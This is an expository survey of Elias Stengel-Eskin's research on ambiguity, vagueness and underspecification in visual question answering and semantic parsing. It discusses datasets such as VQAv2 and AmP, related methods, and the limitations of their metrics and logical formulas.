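# Elias Stengel-Eskin's work on ambiguity in language understanding and question answering

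## Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

A sentence is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct legitimate meanings. For example, "The boy saw the man with the telescope" can mean that the boy looked through the telescope or that the man was carrying it. People often hear such sentences but seldom notice the ambiguity. Programs that answer questions or carry out instructions also have to handle them. But researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have often built their datasets as if each sentence had a single meaning, either overlooking ambiguous sentences or deliberately removing them.

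Elias Stengel-Eskin has worked on that gap since his doctorate. He completed a PhD in computer science at Johns Hopkins University in 2023 under Benjamin Van Durme, spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Mohit Bansal at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin in August 2025. He groups his research around three problems: how AI agents communicate, how language connects to images and actions, and how systems should handle uncertainty, ambiguity and underspecification.

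### Two tasks

Most of the work on ambiguity uses one of two tasks. One is visual question answering (VQA), in which a system receives an image and a written question and returns a written answer. Given a photograph of flowers and the question "What kind of flowers are these?", it might return "daisy". VQAv2, a widely used dataset for the task, has answers from up to ten people for each question. These people, called annotators, are mostly online workers paid by the item.

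Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a formal representation, such as a logical formula or a program. In *Research Statement*, Stengel-Eskin gives the example of a user who asks a digital assistant to "create meeting at noon tomorrow". The assistant might turn the request into a structure built from operations such as CreateEvent and SetTime, then link it to an actual calendar and execute it. A parser that picks the wrong reading can put the meeting on the wrong day.

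### Telling the terms apart

*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues, 2023) counts a question as ambiguous when annotators respond to different underlying questions. An underlying question is the more specific question that a given answer addresses. For example, the answers to one question about flowers included "daisy", "hydrangea" and "purple". The people who wrote "daisy" and "hydrangea" disagree about the species, but both answer the same underlying question. "Purple" answers a different one, about color, which makes the original question ambiguous.

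Underspecification means that the information needed to settle an answer or an interpretation is missing. In visual underspecification, it is missing from the image. For example, annotators answered "not visible" and "empty" when asked "Where is the white wine bottle?" about an image that does not show the bottle. The meaning of the question is clear enough, but the image lacks the fact needed to answer it.

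A question can be ambiguous and also ask for information that the picture doesn't show. Some people answered "What make of motorcycle is that?" with "honda", "suzuki" and "harley davidson", which look like guesses at a brand the picture doesn't reveal. Others answered "dirt bike" and "blue and white", and seem to have taken "make" to mean something other than brand.

A vague word, such as "cloudy", applies by degrees, with no sharp boundary. Someone who understands the question "Is it cloudy?" and can see the whole sky may therefore still want to answer "somewhat". *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme, 2021) offers a test for vagueness. More information, such as a sharper photograph or some context, can often settle an ambiguous or underspecified question, but it cannot settle a vague one. For example, someone who knew the exact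 number of grains in a pile of sand could still be unsure whether to call it a heap.

"Let's have lunch on Tuesday", said on a Monday, is ambiguous because it could mean the next day or Tuesday of the following week. Stengel-Eskin suggests that the listener may need to ask which one. "Let's meet around noon" is vague. The speaker prefers 12:00, but 12:15 would do, and at some unspecified point an arrival is too late to count as "around noon". It would be odd to ask exactly when.

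The terms overlap, and the two main papers use them differently. The lunch invitation lacks a piece of information, so it seems fair to call it underspecified as well as ambiguous. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) treats every ambiguous utterance as underspecified, because such an utterance lacks what a listener would need to decide which interpretation is correct. The paper on images instead treats ambiguity and visual underspecification as different things.

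Both uses of "underspecified" are reasonable, because different information is missing in each case. An ambiguous question doesn't make clear what the speaker meant. The person who asked about the flowers could say whether they meant species or color, but a better photograph wouldn't settle that. The wine-bottle question is clear, but the photograph doesn't show enough of the scene to answer it, so only another photograph would help. Ambiguous utterances are therefore always underspecified as to their interpretation, but many underspecified questions have a clear meaning.

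The paper on images uses the word "ambiguity" in both senses. Its appendix discusses questions like "what color is X?" when X has several colors. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues classify these as ambiguous, and describe them as underspecified questions that force the answerer to guess which option the questioner is interested in.

Sorting real examples is harder than defining the terms. In 2019 Nilavra Bhattacharya, Qing Li and Danna Gurari published about 45,000 VQA examples labelled with the reasons annotators disagreed, with separate labels for ambiguity and lack of visual evidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues later found that many of the examples labelled "ambiguous" were really cases like the wine bottle.

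### People hedge, and an early VQA model did not

In the 2021 paper on vagueness, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared how people and the model LXMERT handle words without sharp boundaries. They took yes/no questions containing one of six descriptors (sunny, cloudy, adult, young, new and old) from VQA and from GQA, a similar dataset whose questions were generated from a grammar instead of written by people. Each descriptor had between 32 and 264 examples. Ten online workers answered each question about an image using a slider from "no" (0) to "yes" (100). The researchers rescaled each worker's scores to adjust for differences in how people used the slider, and dropped workers who fell on the majority's side of the midpoint less than 75% of the time. VQA already had ten yes/no answers per question, so for that dataset they collected slider ratings only for "sunny" and "cloudy", as a check.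 Hao Tan and Mohit Bansal, later Stengel-Eskin's postdoctoral adviser, had published LXMERT in 2019.

About half the examples in each dataset were borderline. In VQA, the researchers called an example borderline if at least one of the ten annotators dissented, which was true of 49.24% of cases. In GQA, they used an average slider score between 15 and 85, which covered 47.20%. On VQA's clear cases, LXMERT's accuracy was lowest for the descriptor "sunny", at 99.67%. It fell to 69.78% on borderline "sunny" questions. The drop was smaller on GQA, where accuracy for "old" did not fall.

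Some of that fall is unavoidable, since no single "yes" or "no" can match annotators who disagree. The model's confidence scores are better evidence. When the images are ordered by average human rating, the ratings rise in a smooth S-shape from "no" to "yes", with the borderline skies in the middle. LXMERT's scores for the same images are mostly close to 0 or 1. Its possible answers included "partly cloudy" and "overcast", but it put more than 98% of its probability on "yes" and "no" combined in every example, and generally almost all of that on one of the two.

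To put a number on the difference, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve,

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − x₀))),

where k sets how steep the curve is and x₀ where its middle lies. The error of the fit was about ten times smaller for the human scores than for the model's, and the model's scores fitted no better than random numbers. The comparison probably flatters people a little: if the fits used the same ordering as the plots, the human averages were bound to rise steadily, and the model's scores were not.

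A second experiment used text alone. The researchers paired common nouns with their own dictionary definitions or with the definition of a related word, and asked people how true each of the 96 resulting statements was. People rated "A baby is a person's brother or sister" as neither clearly true nor clearly false. The curve fitted the human scores with an error of 0.051, against 0.326 for random numbers. Classifiers built on three language models of the period (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) had errors close to or above the random figure.

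The likely cause is the training data. A dataset that records only "yes" or "no" treats the boundary of "cloudy" as known, so training on it does little to make a model hedge. Few philosophers of vagueness would accept that the boundary is known. Some hold that it exists but that nobody can know where it is. Others hold that borderline statements are neither true nor false, or are true to a degree. A third group thinks the boundary moves with the speaker's purposes, and a model could in principle learn this shift if its input included those purposes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the mathematician Émile Borel argued in 1907 that it is a mistake to demand a yes or no when asking whether a vague word applies, and he proposed smooth S-shaped curves of judgment instead.

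LXMERT is long out of date, and its scores are a poor guide to current systems. The finding about people remains more relevant. Their ratings stayed fairly close together even when the sky was a borderline case, so annotators who would have split over "yes" or "no" could largely agree on "about halfway".

### Why languages are ambiguous

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that it would be wasteful for a language to give each meaning its own form. Stengel-Eskin relies on their account in both of his main papers.

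Their first argument comes from information theory. Let M be the set of things a speaker might mean. A listener's uncertainty before hearing anything is the entropy

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log P(m),

measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. Two equally likely meanings give one bit. Now let C be the context, which covers the conversation so far, the surroundings and general knowledge of the world. If context carries any information about meaning, the uncertainty that remains once the listener knows it, H[M|C], is smaller than H[M]. An efficient speaker supplies only the smaller amount. Take the same words out of their context and they no longer carry enough information to pick out one meaning, so they look ambiguous. "Run" has many senses in a dictionary and usually one at a baseball game.

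The second argument is about effort. Some words are easier to say and understand than others because they are short, common or made of familiar sound sequences. If two meanings rarely turn up in the same situation, using the easier word for both saves effort whenever someone needs the second meaning and adds no effort for the first. Easy words should therefore have more meanings, and Piantadosi and colleagues tested this prediction in English, German and Dutch. Shorter and more frequent word forms did have more meanings in all three languages. Familiar sound sequences had the predicted effect in German and Dutch but not in English, and among German syllables, length had the opposite of the predicted effect.

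The paper also disputes Noam Chomsky's claim that ambiguity is a sign that language is badly designed for communication. The linguist Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, replies that the paper misunderstands Chomsky's point. Stengel-Eskin's use of the theory requires only the narrower claim that speakers leave out what they expect listeners to fill in, so it does not depend on who is right about Chomsky.

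That expectation rests on an assumption, which Piantadosi and colleagues state, that speaker and listener have similar models of language and the world and the same ability to use context. They think this holds well enough between people that misunderstandings are rare and their effects can safely be ignored. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues doubt that it holds between a person and a machine. In their example, a listener understands that the fork in "I ate spaghetti with a fork" is a utensil and that the meatballs in "I ate spaghetti with meatballs" are not. They wrote in 2023 that models typically lack human-like common sense and do not have the conversational context.

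The remark about common sense describes much weaker models than today's, but the remark about context depends less on how capable the model is. An assistant that receives "lunch on Tuesday" without the earlier messages, or without the date, lacks information the speaker was relying on, and better reasoning does not supply it.

### Why annotators disagree

People also do badly without context, as VQA shows. One group of workers wrote the questions, and another answered them in a single attempt and couldn't ask what the writer had wanted to know. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues find it unsurprising that ambiguities arise here, and suspect that more context would reduce the disagreement.

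Dataset builders have often treated disagreement among annotators as a quality problem. Because some workers are careless and a few cheat, the builders estimate how reliable each worker is, or collect more answers so that correct ones outnumber errors. These methods work for mistakes, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that they can fail for ambiguity, because annotators may give different answers even when all of them are doing their best.

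Suppose six in ten people take the flower question to be about species and four in ten take it to be about color. Collecting more answers gives a better estimate of that split, but the minority reading is still valid. A dataset builder who records the majority answer as the only correct one discards that reading and penalizes any system that chooses it.

Disagreement alone does not prove ambiguity. Careless errors, missing visual information and forced answers about vague words also cause it, so someone has to read the answers to see whether they address different questions. Agreement is even weaker evidence that a sentence is unambiguous. For AmP, a collection of deliberately ambiguous sentences, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked three people to choose a reading for each of 80 sentences. They split on 38 and agreed on 42. The researchers reasonably took the 38 as a good sign that their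 sentences were ambiguous. But if the three people had chosen at random between two readings, they would have agreed on only about 20 sentences. They evidently shared some preferences, and annotators can easily all choose the same reading of a sentence that has two legitimate ones.

Annotators may also fail to notice the second reading. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that when they labelled questions about images, spotting an ambiguity often took a Gestalt shift, like suddenly seeing a rabbit in a drawing that had looked like a duck. Once they had settled on one interpretation, they found it increasingly hard to see any other.

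## Ambiguous questions about images

Stengel-Eskin's first main paper on ambiguity studies questions about images that can be read in more than one way. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took questions that people had already answered, grouped the answers by the underlying question each one addressed, and had people rewrite each question to fit only one group. They then trained a model to do the rewriting.

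*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) had earlier rewritten ambiguous questions that are answered from text. It used 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, then made the smallest edit to the question that would single out each one. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and went on general release in Britain on 16 November. Often the ambiguity became clear only after someone had read the relevant page. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say that the ambiguity in questions about images lies more often in the wording, because the image already contains most of the information needed to answer.

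The two datasets also differ in what they count as a reading. Min and colleagues give every distinct answer its own question, whereas Stengel-Eskin and colleagues group competing answers under the same question. In the flower example, "daisy" and "hydrangea" both answer "What species of flowers are these?", while "purple" answers "What color of flowers are these?".

### Building the dataset

The candidates came from the VQAv2 examples that Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari had labelled ambiguous. To find the promising ones, the researchers turned each answer into a vector with GloVe, which places words with similar uses close together, and grouped nearby vectors so that "cat" and "feline" would count as one answer. They ranked questions by how evenly the answers split, since a single differing answer is often a mistake.

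Online workers then saw the image, the question and the answers in these provisional groups. They decided whether the question was ambiguous, dragged the answers into groups by underlying question, and edited the question as little as possible to fit each group. Answers with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", could share a group if they answered the same underlying question.

Of 1,249 candidates, the workers skipped 942 and marked 307 as ambiguous. After cleaning, the researchers kept 241 image-question pairs with 1,820 answers and 629 rewritten questions, or between two and three underlying questions per pair on average. The workers rejected three quarters of the candidates even though earlier annotators had labelled them all ambiguous. Some of those labels were loose, but no second worker checked the candidates in the main collection, so some rejected questions may have had a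 second reading that the worker missed.

In two pilot rounds, the researchers measured how often annotators agreed on whether a question was ambiguous. Two local annotators agreed 79.5% of the time, and five online workers agreed 73.5% of the time on average. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance. The local annotation marked 28 of the online pilot's 41 questions as ambiguous, and two people who each marked 28 at random would agree on about 57% of the questions.

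Agreement on the answer groups was higher. The researchers matched two people's groups to maximize their overlap, then computed F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (how few answers are in the wrong group) and recall (how few are missing from the right one). The local annotators reached 92.2 and the online workers 88.4. Everyone started from the same provisional groups, which probably raised the scores. Even so, people seem to find it easier to group answers by reading than to notice that a question has more than one reading.

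### What makes the questions ambiguous

The researchers labelled each question with the causes of its ambiguity, which they grouped into three families. They took many of the labels from PropBank, a collection of sentences annotated with roles such as time, place and cause.

| Family | Types | Example question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based | location, time, kind | "What kind of top is she wearing?" | "white", "sweater", "long sleeve" |
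| Dynamic | cause, purpose, goal, direction, manner | "How is the plane flying?" | "low", "engines", "in air" |
| Pragmatic and other | choosing among options, grouping, visual uncertainty, mistakes | "What is on the right of the picture?" | "mountain", "electric tower, ski pole, and mountain top" |

Location, kind and choosing among options were the most common types.

For the property-based family, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues draw on partition semantics, a theory of questions that Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof set out in 1984. In this theory, a question divides the possible states of the world into cells, one for each complete answer, and answering the question means picking a cell. If John and Mary were the only people, "Who walks?" would have four cells: only John walks, only Mary walks, both walk, or neither walks.

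An ambiguous question leaves open how to divide up the possible answers. Shown a blue children's T-shirt and asked "What kind of shirt is this?", one annotator answers "blue", as opposed to red or green, and another answers "child's", as opposed to "adult". Both can be right because they divide the possibilities differently, one by color and the other by age group. Similarly, "daisy" and "hydrangea" exclude each other as species of flower, but "purple" is a color and is compatible with either. This gives a principled reason to group answers by the question they address instead of by their meaning.

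The paper's title, *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, is an example of the dynamic family. "Why" can ask for a purpose ("to get to the other side") or a cause ("because a dog frightened it"). In the dataset, the purpose and cause labels often occur together on one question, which suggests that some annotators gave a purpose and others a cause. There can also be several readings within one type, since an event may have many causes.

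Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024), in *RAcQUEt*, object that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' dataset mixes many kinds of ambiguity and underspecification, and that answers often differ only in how detailed they are. They cite "Where is the bus going?", which annotators answered with "station" and "around corner". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could reply that the first answer gives a destination and the second a direction. This defence is weaker for "What time of day is it?", where "morning" and "4 o'clock" seem to answer the same question at different levels of precision. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019), put such differences in precision in a separate category from ambiguity.

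Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use the linguist Craige Roberts's notion of a question under discussion to explain how missing context leads to such disagreements. Roberts describes a conversation as a series of moves that raise questions and settle them. In a conversation about what to plant, the question under discussion would be about species, and nobody would answer "purple". Without that context, VQA annotators had to guess the question under discussion. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by giving annotators a context and counting the answers again.

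### Training a model to rewrite questions

The model reverses the usual task. It receives an image and one answer, and produces a question.

1. ViLT, a model that processes images and text together, turns the photograph and the answer into a set of vectors. The researchers first trained their own copy on VQA without the annotated examples, to keep test material out of the training data. They then froze it, so its weights no longer changed.
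2. The vectors go into T5, a language model, in place of its normal word input. T5 writes a question one token at a time.
3. In training, the target is always the question from VQAv2. The model would therefore learn to produce "What kind of flowers are these?" from the flower photograph and "daisy", and the same question from the photograph and "purple".
4. When the trained model rewrites a question, a constraint forces it to include at least one noun phrase from the original. Without the constraint, it turned "Where are the people sitting?" with the answer "park" into "What kind of park is this?". With the constraint, it produced "Where are the people?".

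The model is trained to reproduce ambiguous questions but writes clearer ones, probably because of the rest of its training data. Across thousands of images, "purple" mostly answers questions that begin "What color", and "daisy" mostly answers questions about flowers or plants. A model that has learned those patterns will tend to write a color question for "purple", even for a photograph whose original question said "kind".

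The model could also learn about answer groups from the same patterns, even though it isn't given the groups in training. If "daisy" and "hydrangea" are usually answers to similar questions, the model may learn to represent them similarly.

### Did the model learn the answer groups?

The researchers grouped the answers to each question by running K-means, a standard clustering method, on the model's internal vectors for those answers. They then compared these groups with the ones people had made.

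| Method | Told the number of groups? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | yes | 64.9 | 70.4 | 59.4 |
| ViLT alone | yes | 65.9 | 68.6 | 60.1 |
| GloVe | no | 98.4 | 64.3 | 72.4 |
| All answers in one group | no | 63.4 | 100.0 | 76.3 |
| Full model | yes | 81.9 | 84.0 | 79.0 |

The model has the highest F1, but it beats the trivial method of putting every answer in one group by only 2.7 points. It was also given the number of groups to make, while GloVe was not. GloVe's near-perfect precision and low recall suggest that it split the answers too finely, so giving it the right number might have raised its score considerably.

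The comparison with ViLT is fairer, because both methods were given the number of groups. ViLT did about as well as chance and the full model did 18.9 points better, so the information about underlying questions must have come from the later stage. That stage combines training on question generation with T5's earlier training on text, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The result supports the claim that the model's vectors contain information about answer groups, but it does not show that the model could find the readings of a new question without help.

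### A test with distractors

Similarity to a reference question is a poor measure of a rewrite, since a model that copied the original word for word would score perfectly without removing any ambiguity. The researchers therefore asked people to judge whether answers to the questions were acceptable ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). They took 100 examples, each with three versions of the question: the original, a person's rewrite and the model's rewrite. They paired every version with an answer from the intended group and a distractor from another group, for a total of 600 judgments.

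"Daisy" and "purple" should both be acceptable answers to "What kind of flowers are these?", but only "daisy" should be acceptable for "What species of flowers are these?".

With the original questions, raters' acceptance of the intended and distractor answers did not differ significantly. With both the human and the model rewrites, they accepted the distractor significantly less often than the intended answer. They rated the intended answers slightly less acceptable with the model's rewrites than with the human ones.

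This is the paper's best evidence that the rewriting works, but the model had an advantage because it received an answer from the intended group before it wrote the question. The model does not detect ambiguity or determine which reading a user meant. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest using it after another model has produced several answers, to tell the user which question each one addresses.

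They also acknowledge that the dataset is too small for training large models and that the task is subjective. Most of the examples in the dataset are good, but it misses many others, so it can't show how common ambiguity is in VQA.

### Rewriting without knowing the answer

In *Rephrase, Augment, Reason*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2023) introduced RepARe, a method that rewrites questions without knowing their answers and needs no extra training. A vision-language model (one that takes images and text) first describes the image and the objects relevant to the question. Its language component uses those details to write four new versions of the question. The system answers these and the original, then keeps the answer the model gives the highest probability.

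RepARe raised the accuracy of one version of the model BLIP-2 on VQAv2 from 62.58% to 66.43%. Rewording alone explains little of this gain, since BLIP-2 scored 62.91% when the researchers replaced the detailed questions with plain paraphrases. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind and visually impaired people, the largest overall gain was 7.94 points.

The gains show that added detail helps a model answer, but not that it helps the model find out what the user meant. In the flower example, RepARe would return "daisy" or "purple", whichever answer had the higher model confidence, though the user might have wanted the other. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) uses a more cautious rule for rewriting questions, under which a placeholder should stand in for any missing context that can't be inferred with high confidence.

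### Ambiguous questions and conflicting documents

Another option is to give every valid answer. That is harder when some of the candidate answers are false, as can happen when a system bases its answer on documents it retrieves. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which Stengel-Eskin co-wrote, uses Michael Jordan's year of birth as an example. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. A third gives 1998 for the basketball player, which is wrong. In the earlier paper's terms, 1963 and 1956 answer different underlying questions, while 1963 and 1998 are rival answers to the same one. A good response therefore includes both 1963 and 1956 but leaves out 1998.

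Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 such questions. On average, each has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents, about 1.70 of which are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of a language model. Another copy combines the answers and sends back a summary, and the first copies can then revise their answers. This repeats for up to three rounds.

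With Llama 3.3 70B, the method got 34.4% of RAMDocs right, compared with 32.6% for putting all the documents into one prompt. The gains over the single prompt were 5.8 points with Qwen2.5 72B and 3.0 with GPT-4o-mini. All three models are now old. When the researchers added documents supporting one of two valid answers, the single-prompt approach did worse, by up to 8 points. They think it increasingly favored the better-supported answer and left out the other, which bears on the earlier point about majority answers.

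### Answering, listing or asking

Sometimes the best response is to ask the user a question. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) sorts questions about images into four levels by how many objects the user might mean, and assigns a suitable response to each level. Half of its 7,200 examples are for training and half for testing. GPT-5 wrote the questions and reference answers, and people checked the test half. For each level, the table gives the percentage of test questions to which a model responded in the assigned way.

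| Level | Assigned response | GPT-5 | GPT-5, told the four strategies | Small model trained on AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: clear question | answer | 89.67 | 94.56 | 99.56 |
| 1: "this" or "it", with one obvious object | say which object, then answer | 0.67 | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| 2: two or three candidates | answer for each | 0.33 | 10.67 | 82.22 |
| 3: many candidates | ask which one | 0.78 | 4.78 | 86.33 |

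The Level 1 scores exaggerate the problem. If someone points a camera at a hot dog and asks "What toppings are on this?", "mustard and ketchup" is a good answer, but it doesn't match the assigned response because it doesn't name the hot dog. The line between Levels 2 and 3 is also partly subjective. When three people chose a strategy for each of 50 questions per level, the majority choice matched the assigned strategy for only 32 questions at Level 2 and 32 at Level 3.

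GPT-5's near-zero scores at Levels 2 and 3 still point to a real failure, because models without the training mostly gave one confident answer. People do this much less often. Testoni and colleagues found that people openly acknowledged the ambiguity in 91% of their responses to such questions, compared with 43.3% for GPT-4o, the best model they tested. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5, so these scores don't show how current models perform.

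Training can teach the small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to choose a strategy, but it does not make the model more accurate about the image. The trained model's responses were faithful to the image 81% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.

AQuA also covers less than the 2023 dataset in one respect, because its levels depend on how many objects the user might mean. If a photograph shows a single bunch of flowers, "What kind of flowers are these?" would be a Level 1 question, which calls for a direct answer, even though the user could be asking about either species or color.

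Models can also ask too often. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of about 8 billion parameters on AQuA and a similar dataset, ClearVQA. It combined a prompt with steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to push it toward a behavior. The models then asked for clarification or listed alternatives for 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3% of clear ones.

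The researchers next trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activations whether a question was ambiguous, and used it to set the direction of the push. It was right 93.8% of the time on AQuA and 77.2% on ClearVQA. Unwanted clarifications and lists fell to 17.0%, and the share of questions the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%. The models sometimes chose the right kind of response but got facts about the image wrong. Among 50 responses per model to ambiguous AQuA questions, 26 to 31 listed the possible objects and described them accurately, and another 9 to 16 listed them with errors.

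## Translating ambiguous sentences into logic

Stengel-Eskin's second main paper on ambiguity moves from images to semantic parsing. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that a good parser should assign some probability to each plausible reading of a sentence. A program could then detect its uncertainty and ask the user for clarification. Language models already assign probabilities to strings, so they might capture ambiguity without special training. Existing datasets mostly had one formula per sentence and could not test this, so the researchers built AmP ("Ambiguous Parsing").

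### Five types of ambiguity

AmP makes sentences by filling templates with words from a list. It pairs each ambiguous sentence with two logical forms, LF0 and LF1, which are the formulas for its two readings.

| Type | Example | LF0 | LF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase attachment | "The man saw the boy with the telescope" | The boy had the telescope | The man used the telescope to see the boy |
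| Quantifier scope | "Every cow saw a dog" | There is one dog that every cow saw | Each cow saw a dog, perhaps a different one |
| Inverse scope | "A cow saw every dog" | One cow saw all the dogs | For each dog, some cow saw it, perhaps a different one |
| Pronoun reference | "Mary saw the woman and she smiled" | Mary smiled | The woman smiled |
| Conjunction | "The man drank and ate or swam" | He drank and ate, or else he swam | He drank, and he also ate or swam |

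The formulas treat events as things that can have participants. In the telescope sentence, x is the man, y the boy, z the telescope and a the act of seeing. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and".

LF0: ∃x.∃y.∃z.∃a.∃e. man(x) ∧ boy(y) ∧ saw(a) ∧ agent(a, x) ∧ patient(a, y) ∧ telescope(z) ∧ have(e) ∧ agent(e, y) ∧ patient(e, z)

LF1: ∃x.∃y.∃z.∃a. man(x) ∧ boy(y) ∧ telescope(z) ∧ saw(a) ∧ agent(a, x) ∧ patient(a, y) ∧ instrument(a, z)

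In both LF0 and LF1, the man saw the boy. LF0 adds a state, e, in which the boy has the telescope. LF1 makes the telescope the instrument of the seeing.

### Checking the logic

In the scope sentences, one reading entails the other. If every cow saw the same dog, then each cow saw a dog, so LF0 entails LF1. The same holds for inverse scope, and in the conjunction example LF1 entails LF0. A probability for each reading still makes sense as a guess about what the speaker meant, but the facts don't always determine which reading was intended, because both can be true in a scene with a single dog.

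The paper also paraphrases LF0 as "exactly one dog", which is stronger than the formula, because the formula is still true if every cow saw both Rex and Fido.

A larger problem is how the formulas handle "every". LF0 appears as

∃x.∀y.∃a. cow(y) ∧ dog(x) ∧ saw(a) ∧ agent(a, y) ∧ patient(a, x).

Because ∀y ranges over everything, this means that everything is a cow, including the dog. Standard logic uses an implication: for every y, *if* y is a cow, then y saw the dog.

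This doesn't affect the scores, because the experiments count an output as correct if it matches the stored formula after a program has put the parts in a standard order and replaced the variable names. They don't check whether the formula is true. The stored formulas all follow the same convention, and the order of ∃ and ∀ still distinguishes the two readings. Anyone who wanted to use the formulas in a theorem prover would have to repair them first.

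A parser could also leave the ambiguity in the formula. Minimal Recursion Semantics, which Ann Copestake and colleagues described in 2005, leaves scope open in a single representation, from which a program can recover each reading. Johan Bos had proposed a representation with a similar property in 2004. Such representations avoid listing every reading, but a calendar or database can't act on them until something selects one reading. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used fully specified formulas, which leave that choice to the parser.

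### Building both readings from parts

In the zero-shot experiment, the prompt contained the parts needed for both readings but no example of the ambiguous sentence type. For the telescope type, a prompt might contain these three translations, in shuffled order, followed by the sentence to translate:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Galileo saw Mary | ∃a. saw(a) ∧ agent(a, Galileo) ∧ patient(a, Mary) |
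| Mary with the camera | ∃x.∃a. camera(x) ∧ have(a) ∧ agent(a, Mary) ∧ patient(a, x) |
| Galileo saw with the camera | ∃x.∃a. camera(x) ∧ saw(a) ∧ agent(a, Galileo) ∧ instrument(a, x) |
| Galileo saw Mary with the camera | *(for the model to supply)* |

The researchers tested 200 sentences of each type on seven models: four sizes of Codegen, a model trained on code and text, plus Llama-13B, Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5. Their measure, ZM5, is the percentage of sentences for which both readings appear among the model's five most probable outputs:

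ZM5 = (100/N) Σ [LF0 ∈ T₅] × [LF1 ∈ T₅],

where N is the number of sentences, T₅ is the set of five outputs, and each bracket equals 1 if the formula is in the set and 0 if not.

Of the 35 scores, 28 were 0. The best was 15% (30 of 200 sentences), for the largest Codegen model (16 billion parameters) on conjunctions. No model found both readings of any telescope or scope sentence. The five outputs tended to be variations on a single reading.

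However, a score of 0 may mean either that the model settles on one reading or that it can't write the other formula at all. The second problem was common. When the researchers examined ten wrong outputs of each type from Codegen-16B, nine of the telescope formulas lacked a component, and nine of the scope formulas had ∃ where they needed ∀. GPT-3.5 is a better example of settling on one reading, because it wrote LF1 almost perfectly for telescope and scope sentences and never produced both readings of the same sentence. But the experiment doesn't show whether it could have written LF0 if asked directly.

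### How people read the same sentences

For comparison, the researchers used human readings of 80 sentences, the same ones on which annotators split 38 times. They included 20 sentences of every type except conjunctions, whose readings were hard to put into fluent English. For each sentence, three annotators chose between two paraphrases and marked their confidence on a slider, which the researchers converted into a probability.

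People usually took "every cow saw a dog" to allow several dogs and "a cow saw every dog" to mean that a single cow saw all the dogs. Both preferences follow word order, although some earlier studies found that order has little effect. With pronouns, people usually chose the subject as the referent, so they took Mary to be the one who smiled. Codegen-16B generally favored the same readings for these three types.

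For the telescope type, by contrast, people's choices depended on the words that filled the template. They tended to choose the instrument reading with verbs of looking, such as "saw" with "telescope", but with verbs of touching, such as "picked up" with "mittens", they tended to think the other person had the mittens. Codegen-16B mostly gave sentences of this type the same extreme probability whatever the words were. Its probabilities did vary for pronoun sentences, but they swung from near-certainty in one reading to near-certainty in the other.

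Three annotators give only a rough probability for any one sentence, and their task was easier than the model's because they chose between paraphrases instead of writing formulas. The comparison still shows a weakness in the model, because a parser that ignores the difference between telescopes and mittens misses evidence that people use.

### Prompts with conflicting examples

The second experiment gave the models direct evidence of ambiguity. Each prompt contained ten sentences of the same type, some paired with an LF0 formula and the rest with an LF1 formula. The researchers varied the number of LF0 examples from zero to ten and tested 100 sentences per type at each of the 11 ratios. They assumed that an ideal model would match the ratio in its prompt.

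Two measures test this. FDM compares the readings the model writes with the mix:

FDM = (1/|R|) Σ (|A₀ − r| + |A₁ − (1 − r)|).

Here r is the share of LF0 examples in the prompt, A₀ and A₁ are the shares of test sentences for which the model writes LF0 and LF1, and the sum runs over the set of ratios, R. FIM compares the model's probabilities with the mix:

FIM = (1/|R|) Σ (1/N) Σ (P(LF0) − r)².

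To compute P(LF0), the researchers had the model score both correct formulas, took the lowest token probability in each, and rescaled the two numbers to add up to 1. Lower is better on both measures.

Suppose three of the ten examples show LF0, so r = 0.3. If the model then writes LF0 for 25 of 100 sentences, LF1 for 65 and something wrong for 10, this ratio contributes |0.25 − 0.3| + |0.65 − 0.7| = 0.10 to the FDM average. If the model gives LF0 a probability of 0.4 every time, the ratio contributes (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01 to the FIM average.

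| Type | Codegen-16B FDM | Codegen-16B FIM | Vicuna-13B FDM | Vicuna-13B FIM | Llama-13B FDM | Llama-13B FIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Scope | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
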